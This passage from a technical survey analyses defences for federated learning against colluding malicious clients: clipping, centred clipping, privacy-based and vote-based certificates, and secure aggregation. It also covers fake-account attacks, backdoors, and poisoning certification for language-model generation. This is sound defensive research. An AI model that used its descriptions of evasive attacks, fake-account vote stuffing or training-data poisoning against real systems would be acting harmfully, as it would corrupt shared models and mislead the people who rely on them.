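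The first term shrinks with more rounds, but slowly, because a round makes progress only if the server picks both the best model and a benign client. The probability of this is at least γ/q, or 1 in 5 in the running example. The second term doesn't shrink and can be large. If L is 10 times μ, validation errors of η = 0.01 alone add 1 to the bound on the excess loss.

For a 99% chance of success over 1,000 rounds, δ has to be 0.00001, which requires enough clients to make the vote reliable. According to the published formula, 106 clients are enough for γ = 0.4, q = 2 and r = 0.99. However, the proof omits a square when it applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the chance that a sum of independent variables is far from its expected value. Restoring the square raises the required number to 768. With a longer list, the best model needs a smaller share of the votes to survive, so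 128 clients are enough when q = 3.

The experiments used only 35 clients, a number for which the corrected theorem guarantees little, but the results were good. With 60% of clients Byzantine, the best model on LiD-FL's list had an accuracy of at least 71% on handwritten characters against each of six attacks. Plain averaging, the median, the geometric median and an average that limited the length of each update all fell to 5% or less against at least one attack. Against random noise, however, the average with limited update lengths reached 78%, compared with 71% for LiD-FL. LiD-FL's worst accuracy fell to 60% when the Byzantine clients voted at random among all the models except the best.

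In both the tests and the theorem, all clients' data come from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, benign clients may disagree about which model is best and split their votes. Liu and colleagues leave that case for future work, along with a guarantee for non-convex losses. Voting by validation loss is also a poor defence against backdoors, because a backdoor may hardly affect that loss.

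### Fake accounts and the assumed limit

Liu and colleagues designed their method partly for attackers who register many fake clients, but it still needs a minimum share of benign clients. Suppose there are 16 benign clients and the list holds two models. An attacker with 34 fake accounts can give 17 votes to each of the other two candidates and remove the model that all 16 benign clients prefer.

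Every rule that takes f as an input also depends on whoever controls registration. The server could raise f̂ whenever new accounts appear, but this reduces the model's accuracy even if the accounts are harmless, and it stops working once fake clients reach half of the total. A longer list of models has no such fixed limit, but with 16 benign clients, each extra model forces the attacker to register only 17 more accounts, while every client must download and test another model each round.

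## Limiting the size of each update and adding noise

In clipping, the server shortens every update that exceeds a fixed length and then averages all the updates, so no client can move the model far in one round. Clipping doesn't require comparing updates with one another, as most of the rules so far do, or estimating how many clients collude, as many do. If the server also adds random noise to the average, it can make guarantees about the finished model's predictions as well as its parameters. Both measures also limit what benign clients contribute, and both are harder to enforce when encryption hides individual updates from the server.

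### The most a group can do in one round

With a limit S, the server leaves an update u alone if its length is at most S and otherwise multiplies it by S/‖u‖, which preserves its direction. Let m′ be the mean of the clipped benign updates and g′ the mean of the clipped colluding updates. The server's average is m′ + α(g′ − m′), just as under plain averaging. Neither mean can be longer than S, so they are at most 2S apart, and the group moves the average by at most

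2αS = 2fS/n.

If every update is clipped to length S, 4 colluders among 20 clients can move the average at most 0.4S away from the mean of the benign updates, m′, however many parameters the model has. They can move it that far only if every benign update has length S and the same direction. Late in training, benign updates mostly cancel, so m′ is close to zero and the limit is closer to αS, or 0.2S, where α is the fraction of clients that collude.

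Clipping has no finite robustness coefficient κ, because colluders can still shift the average when all benign updates are identical. Plain averaging has no finite κ either, but clipping's error has an absolute limit.

The errors can accumulate. In a direction that benign data don't constrain, the group can move the model by 0.2S every round, which comes to 200S after 1,000 rounds. Where the benign loss has curvature a, benign clients push back by ηaw when the model is a distance w from their optimum (η is the learning rate). The two forces balance at

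w = αS / ((1 − α)ηa).

If a fraction α = 0.2 of clients collude and the learning rate is η = 0.1, the model settles 2.5S from the benign optimum in a direction with curvature a = 1, and 50S away in a direction with a = 0.05, where S is the clipping bound. Clipping therefore does not fix the main weakness of relying on benign clients to dilute malicious updates, because colluding clients still move the model furthest in directions where the loss is flat.

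### How clipping distorts benign updates

Lowering S reduces the group's influence proportionally, but it also distorts the benign mean. Suppose 12 of 16 benign clients send −1 and the other 4 send 5, so their mean is 0.5. With S = 1, the server clips each 5 to 1 and the mean becomes −0.5, so the model moves in the wrong direction even without an attack. In general, clipping shifts the benign mean by at most the average amount it removes from the benign updates, which is 1 in this example. The bound 2fS/n doesn't include this shift, because it measures the group's effect relative to the clipped benign mean.

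A skewed distribution from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) illustrates the trade-off. Its values start at 1 and have density 3/x⁴, so the mean is 1.5. Clipping values at S lowers the mean by 1/(2S²), which is 0.125 for S = 2 and 0.02 for S = 5. But a colluding fifth of the clients can shift the average by about 0.7 if S = 2 and 1.3 if S = 5.

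A single limit may suit one stage of training and not another, because gradients change in length as the model improves. Many servers clip updates before they apply a robust rule. In *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) report that clipping with a fixed limit helps against some attacks but has no effect or does harm against others. They propose an adaptive limit instead.

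Clipping is particularly useful when gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian distribution. The variance V may then be infinite, in which case a guarantee that the squared error is at most κV gives no finite bound. Clipped updates always have finite variance because none is longer than S. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails* that existing robust methods struggle with such noise. Their method combines momentum with clipping and with normalisation, which rescales each update to a fixed length and keeps only its direction.

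### Clipping around a running estimate

Ordinary clipping measures length from zero, which gives colluders more influence than necessary when benign updates are long but similar. If benign updates have length 10 and lie within 1 of their mean, the limit S has to be about 10 to leave them unchanged, and colluders who make up a fifth of the clients can shift the average by 4. If the server measured distances from a point near the benign mean, it could use a limit of about 1 and keep the shift to about 0.2.

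Karimireddy and colleagues call this centred clipping. The server starts from an estimate v and replaces it with

v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖),

where xᵢ is client i's update and τ is the clipping radius. By default, v is the aggregate from the previous round and the server takes only one such step. The cost is proportional to the number of clients, as it is for the coordinate-wise median.

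Their theorem covers groups with at most 10% of the clients. After l steps, the expected squared error is at most

3(9.7α)ˡ × D₀² + 4000αρ²,

where D₀² is the expected squared distance from the starting point to the benign mean and ρ² is a limit on the expected squared distance between two benign updates, about twice the benign variance. With 1 colluder among 20 clients, the second term allows an error of 20 benign standard deviations. Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise the constants.

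A much better bound appears in a 2026 paper by Wang, Sheng and colleagues, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*. They give centred clipping a robustness coefficient of

κ = 4α / (1 − 2√(α(1 − α)))

for any share below one half. This is 0.35 for 1 colluder among 20 clients and 4 for 4 colluders.

Even these values are too high for a well-chosen radius. Let D be the distance from v to the benign mean. One step reduces D to at most

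αD + ατ + (1 − α)(D² + V)/(4τ).

The first term remains because only a share 1 − α of the clients pull v towards the benign mean. The second is the colluders' maximum pull. The third limits the distortion of benign updates, because shortening a vector from length r to τ removes at most r²/(4τ). The best radius is

τ = ½√((1 − α)(D² + V)/α),

half the one that Wang and colleagues use. With this radius, repeated steps bring the squared error down to at most fV/(n − 2f), the same limit as for the trimmed mean. For 4 colluders among 20 clients, it is V/3.

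The server doesn't know D or V, so it must estimate the radius. Wang and colleagues use the median of each coordinate and the median distance from it. In their digit experiments, this estimate worked about as well as the true values. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) proposes a radius that adjusts automatically over several steps and doesn't require the benign variance. A single step also needs a good starting point, and *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) states the guarantee only for a starting point close to the benign mean.

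### Centred clipping and the Huber loss

The Huber loss, a standard tool in robust statistics, grows with the square of a distance up to τ and linearly beyond that. Each step of centred clipping is a gradient step on the average Huber loss between v and the updates. Repeating the step until v stops moving minimizes this average loss, which is why Wang and colleagues treat centred clipping and Huber loss minimization as equivalent. A single step generally stops short of the minimum.

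According to *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), centred clipping approaches the geometric median as the radius τ goes to zero, while according to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, it returns the starting point. The two descriptions are compatible. The minimum of the Huber loss approaches the geometric median as τ shrinks, but a fixed number of steps of length at most τ can't reach it. Both papers agree that a very large radius gives the plain average.

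In *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Zhao, Yu and Wan minimise the Huber loss directly. When all clients' data come from the same distribution, the method's error has an optimal dependence on the share of attackers, and the server needs only a rough estimate of that share. The method also allows clients to have different amounts of data.

The colluders' common direction matters here too. Let A be the length of the average of the unit vectors that point from the final v to each colluding update, so A = 1 if all the colluders pull the same way. If the colluders are outside the radius and all benign updates are inside it, Wang and colleagues show that the squared error is

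αA²V / (1 − (1 + A²)α).

For 4 colluders among 20 clients, this is V/3 if the colluders share a direction. If their directions are random, A² is about 1/4, so this is about V/15.

Wang and colleagues regard this error as a bias and propose a truncated rule that ignores updates outside the radius instead of shortening them. In the earlier example, the benign clients send 1, 2, …, 16, whose mean is 8.5. Suppose the radius is 9.2, two benign standard deviations, and both rules start from 8.5. If the 4 colluders each send 1,000, centred clipping settles at about 10.8, but the truncated rule stays at 8.5. If they each send 16, their updates are inside the radius, and both rules return the plain average of all 20 updates, which is 10.

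The truncated rule is more sensitive to its starting point. If colluders send 1,000 and the rule starts at the plain average of 206.8, a radius of 9.2 would exclude every update and v would never move. Centred clipping would move v about 5.5 closer to the benign values at each step. The theorem for the truncated rule avoids this failure by using a radius that grows with the distance from the benign mean, but the server must then estimate that distance. The published coefficient is the same for both rules, so the reasons to prefer truncation are its handling of distant outliers and its experimental results.

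### Tests of centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier with 25 clients, 5 or 11 of them Byzantine, and centred clipping gave the best results in almost every test. They also trained a digit classifier without attackers, on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. With Krum and the two medians, the classifier learned only the two most common digits and reached about 75% accuracy, while centred clipping was unaffected.

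They report that accuracy hardly changed when they varied the radius from 0.1 to 1,000. This may be due more to the attacks than to the method. Wang and colleagues point out that some of those attacks used vectors no longer than the benign ones, and a radius of 1,000 would rarely clip such vectors.

When Wang and colleagues tested longer vectors, the Huber method often failed. With 5 Byzantine clients among 20 on digit images, its lowest accuracy across six attacks was 10%, compared with 88% for the coordinate-wise median and 95% for the truncated rule. It did better than the truncated rule against subtle attacks. With 7 Byzantine clients, its accuracy against the two subtlest was 94% and 96%, compared with 92% and 94% for the truncated rule.

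One result conflicts with the explanation that the bias grows with the number of colluders. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the Huber method's accuracy under one attack rose from 11% with 2 attackers among 25 clients to 42% with 4. The attackers' vectors were longer when there were fewer attackers, but length shouldn't matter once clipping has converged. The ten steps per round may have been too few, in which case a better starting point or more steps might have prevented some of the failures.

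### Noise and privacy for whole clients

Even a small shift can change a prediction, so limits on length alone don't certify any particular answer. Random noise can help, because it makes a model trained with the group hard to distinguish from one trained without it. Differential privacy makes this idea precise. A randomised training procedure M has user-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two sets of clients that differ in one client and any set E of possible models,

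P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ,

where D and D′ are the data of the two sets of clients. A smaller ε means that one client can change the distribution of trained models less. The definition protects clients' privacy because nobody can learn much about a client from a model that would have been almost as likely without it.

In the standard method, the server clips each update to length S, sums the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σS to every coordinate, and divides by m, the number of clients in the round. Along any one direction, k colluders can shift the average by at most 2kS/m, and the noise has a standard deviation of σS/m, so the largest possible shift in a single round is 2k/σ times the noise's standard deviation. Over T rounds, a repeated shift can grow in proportion to T, but the noise grows only in proportion to √T, so longer training gives weaker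 privacy for the same σ.

For a model with d parameters, the noise typically has a total length of σS√d/m. With a million parameters, σ = 1 and 20 hospitals, this is 50S, while the average update is no longer than S. With 20,000 phones per round, the noise is only 0.05S. User-level privacy is therefore much more practical for systems with many clients.

### What group privacy means for colluders

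The definition covers one client, but applying it k times covers a group of k. The group's guarantee has kε in place of ε, and δ grows by a factor of (e^{kε} − 1)/(e^ε − 1). If ε = 0.5, k colluders can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^{0.5k}, ignoring δ.

| Colluders, k | Largest factor, e^{kε} |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 22,000 |

A harmful outcome with a 0.1% probability without the colluders could rise to about 1.2% with 5 of them, but with 20 there is no useful limit. For a given ε, the limit on this increase depends on the number of colluders, not on their share of all clients. A larger system is safer only if it uses its size to reach a smaller ε without losing too much accuracy.

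*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2023) derives two guarantees from group privacy. Both guarantees hold for any attack strategy and, unlike the bounds based on κ, require no assumption about how similar benign clients are.

**Certified prediction.** Let p be the model's expected confidence in its most likely label for some input, averaged over the randomness in training, and let q be its expected confidence in the runner-up. Ignoring δ, a group of k colluders can divide p by at most e^{kε} and multiply q by at most e^{kε}, so the label can't change if p/q is greater than e^{2kε}. The full condition is

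k < (1/(2ε)) × ln[(p(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (q(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.0029, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the right side is 4.2, so the prediction is safe from up to 4 colluders. If the model were completely confident (p = 1 and q = 0), the limit would rise only to 5.4.

Xie and colleagues trained a model to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with 200 clients. They could certify predictions against at most about 4 colluders, at ε ≈ 0.63, and the model's accuracy without an attack was 97%. A later passage in the paper gives about 5 colluders at ε ≈ 0.4, which doesn't fit the claim that 0.63 was the best setting. Both figures are at most 2.5% of the clients, on a very easy task. The certified number of colluders fell when clients' data differed more, because the model became less confident.

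The certificate applies to the average prediction of many models, which the server estimates by retraining. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models, each of which adds ε to the clients' privacy loss. By their accounting, the total loss at ε = 0.63 is 630, far too high to protect anyone's privacy. Training fewer models reduces this loss but makes the estimate less certain. On pictures of aeroplanes and birds, they certified robustness to up to 4 colluders with a total privacy loss of about 10 and a confidence level of 80%.

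**A lower bound on the attacker's cost.** The cost J measures how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, it could be the average loss on inputs with the trigger, counting the attacker's label as correct. If J can't exceed C, k colluders can't reduce the expected cost below

e^{−kε}J − δC(1 − e^{−kε})/(e^ε − 1),

where J is the cost without an attack. At ε = 0.5, again ignoring δ, 1 colluder can reduce the cost to no less than 61% of its original value, and 5 can reduce it to no less than 8%. In the experiments, strong attacks by a few colluders came close to the bound. Larger groups did less damage than it allows, so either stronger attacks exist or the bound is loose. Colluders gained little by multiplying their updates by 50 or 100, since the server clipped them.

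### Why more privacy can weaken a certificate

Reducing ε raises e^{−kε}, so it always improves the second guarantee if J stays the same. The first guarantee also depends on the model's confidence, which falls as the server adds noise to reduce ε. At first the smaller ε helps more than the loss of confidence hurts, but with enough noise the model can't distinguish between the labels, so p and q are equal and the server can't certify anything. Xie and colleagues therefore found the best results at an intermediate ε, about 0.63 for digits and 0.15 for aeroplanes and birds.

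A model doesn't have to be useful to meet the second guarantee. If the training data has no effect on the model, its cost J is the same with or without colluders. Xie and colleagues conclude that more privacy always strengthens this guarantee, and their experiments support this, but J can also change with the noise. A confident clean model has a high J because it gives the attacker's label very little probability. Enough noise could make that model guess at random, which would lower J even without an attack.

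### Noise on the whole model

The server can clip and perturb the model instead of the updates. In each round of *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), it averages the updates, shortens the model's whole parameter vector to length ρ if it is longer, adds Gaussian noise and sends the result to the clients. In the last round it shortens the vector but adds no noise. To classify an input, the server makes many noisy copies of the finished model and takes a majority vote. CRFL requires one training run, compared with 1,000 for the previous method.

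The proof compares training with and without the attack. After clipping, the two models are at most 2ρ apart, and the noise makes their distributions overlap. If the noise has standard deviation s in each coordinate, at most a fraction 2Φ(ρ/s) − 1 of any difference between the distributions remains after each benign round, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ρ = s, this fraction is 0.68, so ten benign rounds after the attack reduce the difference to at most about 2% of its original size.

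For large models, this effect nearly vanishes. With a million parameters, noise at s = ρ would be about 1,000 times as long as the model's parameter vector. For the noise to be half as long as that vector, ρ/s must be about 2,000, which makes the fraction practically 1. The certificate would then have to come almost entirely from the noisy copies at the end.

CRFL also assumes that the colluders attack only once, all in the same round, by training on examples with limited alterations and enlarging their updates. They train normally in every other round. Cao, Zhang and colleagues, who designed FLCert, object that the certificate covers only this kind of attack. It offers no guarantee against 4 hospitals that collude in every round, or against a client that sends an arbitrary vector.

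### When the server can't see individual updates

If the server does the clipping and adds the noise, clients have to trust it with their updates, which can reveal private data. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum to the server. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 have updates 2, 4 and 9, and the masks are 50 for clients 1 and 2, 7 for clients 1 and 3, and 20 for clients 2 and 3. If the lower-numbered client in each pair adds the mask, they send 59, −26 and −18. Each number alone looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum, which is 15.

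Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. If one client sends an update of 900 instead of 9, the sum is large, but the server can't identify which client caused it. Without the individual updates, the server can't sort the values for a median, compute distances for Krum, or shorten a long update. Secure aggregation therefore blocks most robust rules, and a single colluder regains the unlimited influence it has under plain averaging.

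Colluders would ignore a request to clip their own updates, so the server can require a zero-knowledge proof that each hidden update has length at most S and reject any client that can't provide one. The bound 2fS/n then holds again, though the proof doesn't reveal whether several short updates share a direction.

The same approach works for one step of centred clipping. Every client can know v and τ, so each can compute its own clipped difference from v, and the server needs only the sum. Karimireddy and colleagues note that a single step is compatible with secure aggregation. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* shows that centred rules split into one term per client in this way, and that no robust rule does so without side information such as v and τ.

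If each client adds an equal share of the noise before masking its update, colluders can leave theirs out. With 4 colluders among 20 clients, the total noise variance falls by a fifth, and each benign client has to add 25% more variance to make up for it.

### Computing distances in private

Some rules need only the distances between updates, and Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, let the server learn these without seeing the updates themselves. Their protocol makes nearest neighbour mixing possible:

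1. Each client splits its gradient into shares, one per client, so that a group of up to z clients learns nothing by pooling its shares.
2. For every pair of gradients, each client uses its shares to compute a share of the squared distance and sends it to the server.
3. The server reconstructs the distances, correcting for false shares, and finds each gradient's n − f nearest neighbours.
4. The clients and the server compute the mixed gradients in hidden form, without telling the clients who the neighbours are.
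5. The server learns the distances between the mixed gradients and uses them to apply Krum or MultiKrum.

The robustness coefficient is at most (8f/(n − f)) × (κ + 1), the same bound as for mixing without encryption. The number of clients, n, must exceed both 3f and 2(z + f). If the same colluders send malicious updates and pool their shares, then z = f and n must be greater than 4f. The running example, with 20 clients and 4 colluders, meets this condition, but it would not with a fifth colluder. Without encryption, the same rule has a guarantee for up to 9 colluders.

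The privacy is incomplete because the server learns every distance between gradients and between mixed gradients. Egger and Bitar also assume that the server doesn't collude with any client. A dishonest server that knew some clients' gradients could use the distances to narrow down the other clients' gradients.

Clients must also send much more data. With n clients and d model parameters, each client sends on the order of dn² numbers. For 20 clients and a million parameters, that is 400 million numbers, compared with a million for an ordinary update. Egger and Bitar reduce this by having clients estimate gradients from changes in the loss along random directions, so they send far fewer numbers. They tested this version on fine-tuning language models and report that it achieved state-of-the-art performance while keeping the updates private.

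## Voting among separately trained models

In most of the methods so far, colluders help train the single model that everyone uses, so they may be able to change some of its predictions. Ensemble federated learning trains many models on different groups of clients and has them vote on each prediction. A colluder can corrupt only the models it helps to train, and the other models can outvote those. This makes it possible to guarantee that an individual prediction will not change under any attack by a limited number of clients.

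### From groups to a certificate

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, introduced the method with randomly sampled groups that can overlap. FLCert, the 2022 extension by Cao and colleagues, adds a version with disjoint groups:

1. The server assigns each client to one of N groups by hashing its user ID, which acts like a random draw but always gives the same result.
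2. Each group trains its own model using federated averaging or any other method. The server fixes the random seed, so the same clients behaving the same way always produce the same model.
3. To classify an input, the server asks all N models for a label and returns the most common one. If there is a tie, the label with the lowest class number wins.

A colluder belongs to only one group. At worst it controls that group's model completely and moves one vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which cuts the margin by 2. If the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the prediction is therefore safe from up to

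m* = (v₁ − v₂ − t)/2, rounded down,

colluders, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. This number is the prediction's certified security level.

Suppose 340 of 500 models vote for one label, 120 vote for the runner-up, and 40 vote for various other labels. The margin is 220, so 110 colluders can tie the top two labels at 230 votes. Ties go to the lower class number, so the certified level is 110 if the original winner has the lower number and 109 if the runner-up does.

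The server can also apply the formula to votes that colluders may already have influenced. Replacing m colluders with benign clients would change at most m votes, so if the margin is more than 2m, the label would have been the same without the colluders.

### Why a common direction hardly helps

Colluders gain a large advantage under plain averaging by pushing their updates in a common direction, but in a vote among disjoint groups each colluder can change at most one vote, whatever direction its updates take. Coordination still helps them agree on a replacement label. In the example, 110 colluders can force a tie by moving votes to the runner-up, but forcing one would take 220 if they scattered the votes over less popular labels. Coordination therefore at most halves the number of colluders needed, provided that each already takes a vote from the winner.

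The certificate also doesn't depend on the length of the updates or the number of training rounds, because it assumes that a colluder controls its group's model from the start. It covers backdoors too, since the server can count votes on an input that contains the trigger. Cao and colleagues found similar certified accuracy with and without triggers, because a small trigger rarely changes a clean model's prediction.

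### Random groups

In the random version, each group is a random sample of k of the n clients. If the server trains a model for every possible group, m colluders can affect only the groups that contain at least one of them. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of models that vote for the top two labels. The prediction is safe as long as

p₁ − p₂ > 2 × (1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients out of n. The certified level is the largest m that satisfies this condition.

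There are usually far too many groups to train a model for each, so the server samples some and estimates the vote shares. It uses a cautious lower limit for p₁ and assumes that all other votes go to the runner-up. The table compares the certified levels for 1,000 clients, with two clients per group (on average, for disjoint groups). The last column allows a 0.1% chance of any false certificate among 10,000 test inputs.

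| Votes among 500 models | Disjoint groups | Random groups, exact shares | Random groups, estimated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 to 120 | 109 or 110 | 116 | about 33 |
| 500 to 0 | 249 or 250 | 292 | 270 |

When the vote shares are known exactly, random groups do slightly better because some contain two colluders, who can change only one vote between them. Estimating the shares removes most of the certificate when the vote is fairly close. Cao and colleagues observed the same pattern on three datasets, where disjoint groups did better against few malicious clients and random groups did better against many.

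Estimation fails when there are too few models. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the random version with 20 models couldn't certify any prediction against even one malicious client. Even if all 20 models agree, the cautious lower limit for p₁ is only about 45%, which isn't a majority.

### What tightness means

Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for random groups, no larger certified level is possible without assumptions about how each group trains its model. For any larger number of colluders, they construct a training method that is consistent with the known limits on p₁ and p₂ but under which the label changes or is tied. The same result holds for disjoint groups, because m* + 1 colluders can change the label if they are in different groups that voted for the winner and each controls its group's model.

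An attack by m* + 1 colluders may still fail, because several of them may be in the same group or a group may use a trimmed mean that limits their influence. The certificate doesn't account for either possibility, and Cao and colleagues list its failure to use knowledge of the training method as a limitation.

### Certified accuracy on handwritten digits

Certified accuracy at m is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly with a certified level of at least m. In their 2021 experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues used 1,000 clients and 500 models, each trained by 10 randomly chosen clients. Certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients and fell to zero at 61, because under the formula even a unanimous vote of 500 such models has a certified level of at most 60.

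In 2022, FLCert divided 1,000 clients into 500 disjoint groups. When clients had similar data, the correct label led by at least 200 votes on 81% of test images, enough to guarantee the result against 100 malicious clients. When clients' data differed more, the figure was about 74%. By comparison, the certificates from differential privacy covered about 4 malicious clients out of 200 on a task with only two digits.

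These results are four or five years old, and MNIST is an easy dataset, but they show that a vote can protect many predictions when a tenth of the clients are malicious. With ordinary federated averaging, a single malicious client reduces the certified accuracy to zero.

### The price of small groups

To certify any prediction against f colluders, the server needs at least 2f disjoint groups. With n clients in total, the average group can therefore have at most n/(2f) = 1/(2α) clients, where α = f/n is the colluders' share. For α = 0.2, the limit is 2.5 clients. A larger system with the same α can train more models, but the limit on average group size stays the same.

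In the running example, 20 hospitals could form ten groups of two. Certifying a prediction against 4 colluders would then require at least nine of the ten models to agree on it, or all ten if the runner-up would win a tie. Five groups of four would train better models but couldn't certify anything against more than 2 colluders.

On MNIST, each of the 1,000 clients has about 60 training images, so a group of two has about 120 of the 60,000. With no malicious clients, the vote is less accurate than a single model trained by all the clients. Larger groups narrow this gap, but each colluder then affects a larger share of the models.

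Training hundreds of models need not mean more work for the clients, because with disjoint groups each client trains only one. Cao and colleagues compared training the group models for 100 rounds, with every group member taking part in each round, to training a single model for 1,000 rounds, with a tenth of the clients in each. The work per client is the same. After 100 rounds, the groups' certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients was 73%, close to its maximum of 74%. Overlapping groups require more work from each client. In a test with 30 smartphone users, the 2021 method trained a model for each of the 435 possible pairs, so every user helped train 29 models. Both versions also require storing all the models and running them on every input, though the models can run in parallel.

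Fake accounts remain a problem because the certificate's limit applies to accounts rather than attackers. Hashing stops a client from changing groups after it registers, but an attacker can keep registering new accounts. If accounts fall into groups at random, about 350 fake ones would reach half of 500 groups, and about 3,400 would reach all of them. The certificate covers at most 250 accounts, so it doesn't protect against either attack.

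### Mixing clients with different data

Random groups work less well when clients hold very different data, because a group may have no examples of some classes. In *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026), each client first trains briefly and sends an update, and the server clusters these updates to infer which clients have similar data. The server then forms each group by taking one client from each cluster.

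The test of this method used 100 clients that each held images of only two digits, with five different pairs of digits among them. The server formed 20 groups of five. With 50 images per client, certified accuracy stayed above 80% against up to 5 malicious clients, compared with 2 for random groups. It stayed above 20% against up to 9, close to the limit of 10 for 20 votes, compared with 5 for random groups. Grouping similar clients together gave an accuracy of only 27% even without an attack, because no model learned to distinguish digits held by different kinds of clients.

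Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that malicious clients could manipulate their first updates to influence which cluster they join, which would help them spread out. When the server assigned groups by hashing, 10 malicious clients landed in only 8.7 of the 20 groups on average.

The effect on the certificate looks more serious than they suggest. The proof for disjoint groups requires that the attack not change the membership of any group without a colluder. In CARVY-FL, the size of the largest cluster determines the number of groups. If one false update moves a client between two clusters of 20, their sizes become 19 and 21, and the server forms 21 groups instead of 20. Benign clients may then change groups, so one colluder could affect many votes. The certified figures hold only if the server fixes the groups before colluders can influence them.

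### Combining probabilities instead of votes

Each hospital could also train a model on its own data and send the server only that model's predictions. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Malicious clients can send false class probabilities, and which clients are malicious may change from one input to the next. The server applies a robust rule such as the trimmed mean to the probabilities and returns the most likely label.

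Since a small error can flip a close decision, the guarantee depends on how far the most likely label leads. Dhasade and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean gives the same label as the average of all uncorrupted predictions if the gap between that average's top two probabilities is at least

2 × (√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) × σ.

The probabilities that the models assign to each label have a variance, and σ² is the largest of these variances over all labels. With 4 colluders among 20 clients, the gap must be at least 4.65σ using the published value of κ, or 2.29σ using the exact value of 1/3.

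Counting votes can give a stronger guarantee when the models are confident but disagree. If 15 models give one label a probability of 1 and the other 5 give another label a probability of 1, the gap between the average probabilities is 0.5, but the theorem requires 0.99, even with the exact κ. The vote certificate still covers at least 4 colluders.

### Extending the vote to generated text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the ones after it. A certificate for the tenth token alone therefore gives no protection if an attacker can change the third. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have an ensemble vote on every token and continue from the winning text. The certificate for a passage is the lowest certified level among its tokens.

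Voting among language models can certify stability, which means that an attacker can't change any token, and validity, which means that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee. For example, if 500 models vote 340 to 120 on the next token, an attacker needs to control about 110 models to replace the winner with the runner-up, but about 170 to produce a token that had no votes.

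These certificates are stated in terms of poisoned training examples, not clients. The argument also applies to federated learning if each model is trained on data from a separate group of clients, because a client that poisons all its examples can then change only one vote. Ghitu and Wicker didn't test this setting.

The guarantees for free text cover only a small number of tokens. With 20 models trained on human preference data, simple voting certified the stability of about the first 6 tokens on average against one poisoned example, and half a token or less against nine. A more elaborate vote with run-offs raised these averages to about 8 and 1. For validity, the averages were 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and 8 to 9 against nine.

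Results were much stronger when the model only had to choose a software tool from 150 options. With 500 models and 50,000 training examples, the median certificate covered 249 poisoned examples, almost the maximum. Running all 500 models on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Voting on whole phrases would reduce the delay for longer text, but models that word the same answer differently would split the vote.

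The certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All the models start from the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor in it could affect every vote. Federated groups would have the same weakness if they started from a model that colluders had helped to train.

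## What experiments show about the influence that remains

A proved bound is an upper limit on the damage colluders can do, while an experiment gives only a lower limit on the worst damage, because somebody may still devise a stronger attack. The two limits are usually far apart. Allouah and colleagues prove that when 4 of 17 clients are Byzantine and the server combines momentum, nearest neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean, the expected squared gradient settles at or below 36κG². Since κ is at most 3.6 here, the limit is about 128G², which a network that has learned almost nothing could meet. In their digit test with the same method and numbers of clients, accuracy reached at least 79% under each of five attacks.

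The bounds can also rank methods in the wrong order. Without mixing, the trimmed mean has the smallest possible κ, 4/9, while the geometric median's κ is at least 1.6, by the same argument that gave 1.29 for 20 clients. Yet the trimmed mean's lowest accuracy was 27%, compared with 58% for the geometric median.

### Why strong colluders stay near the benign updates

Under a robust rule, the harm an update does depends on its distance from the benign mean and on how much influence the rule leaves it at that distance. An update at the benign mean does no harm, and one very far away does little because the rule trims, shortens or drops it. The most harmful updates lie in between, often near the edge of the benign spread, where the server can't reject them without also rejecting benign clients. In the earlier example, colluders who sent 16, the highest benign value, shifted MultiKrum's result,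 while those who sent 1,000 didn't. Colluders can repeat such a shift every round, and they can make it larger if benign updates differ widely.

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe several attacks that keep malicious updates within the spread of the benign ones. In one, the distance from a malicious update to any benign update never exceeds the largest distance between two benign updates. Such attacks assume that the colluders can see the benign updates. Real attackers would usually have to estimate the spread from their own data, and they might overestimate it.

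### Digit and image tests from 2023

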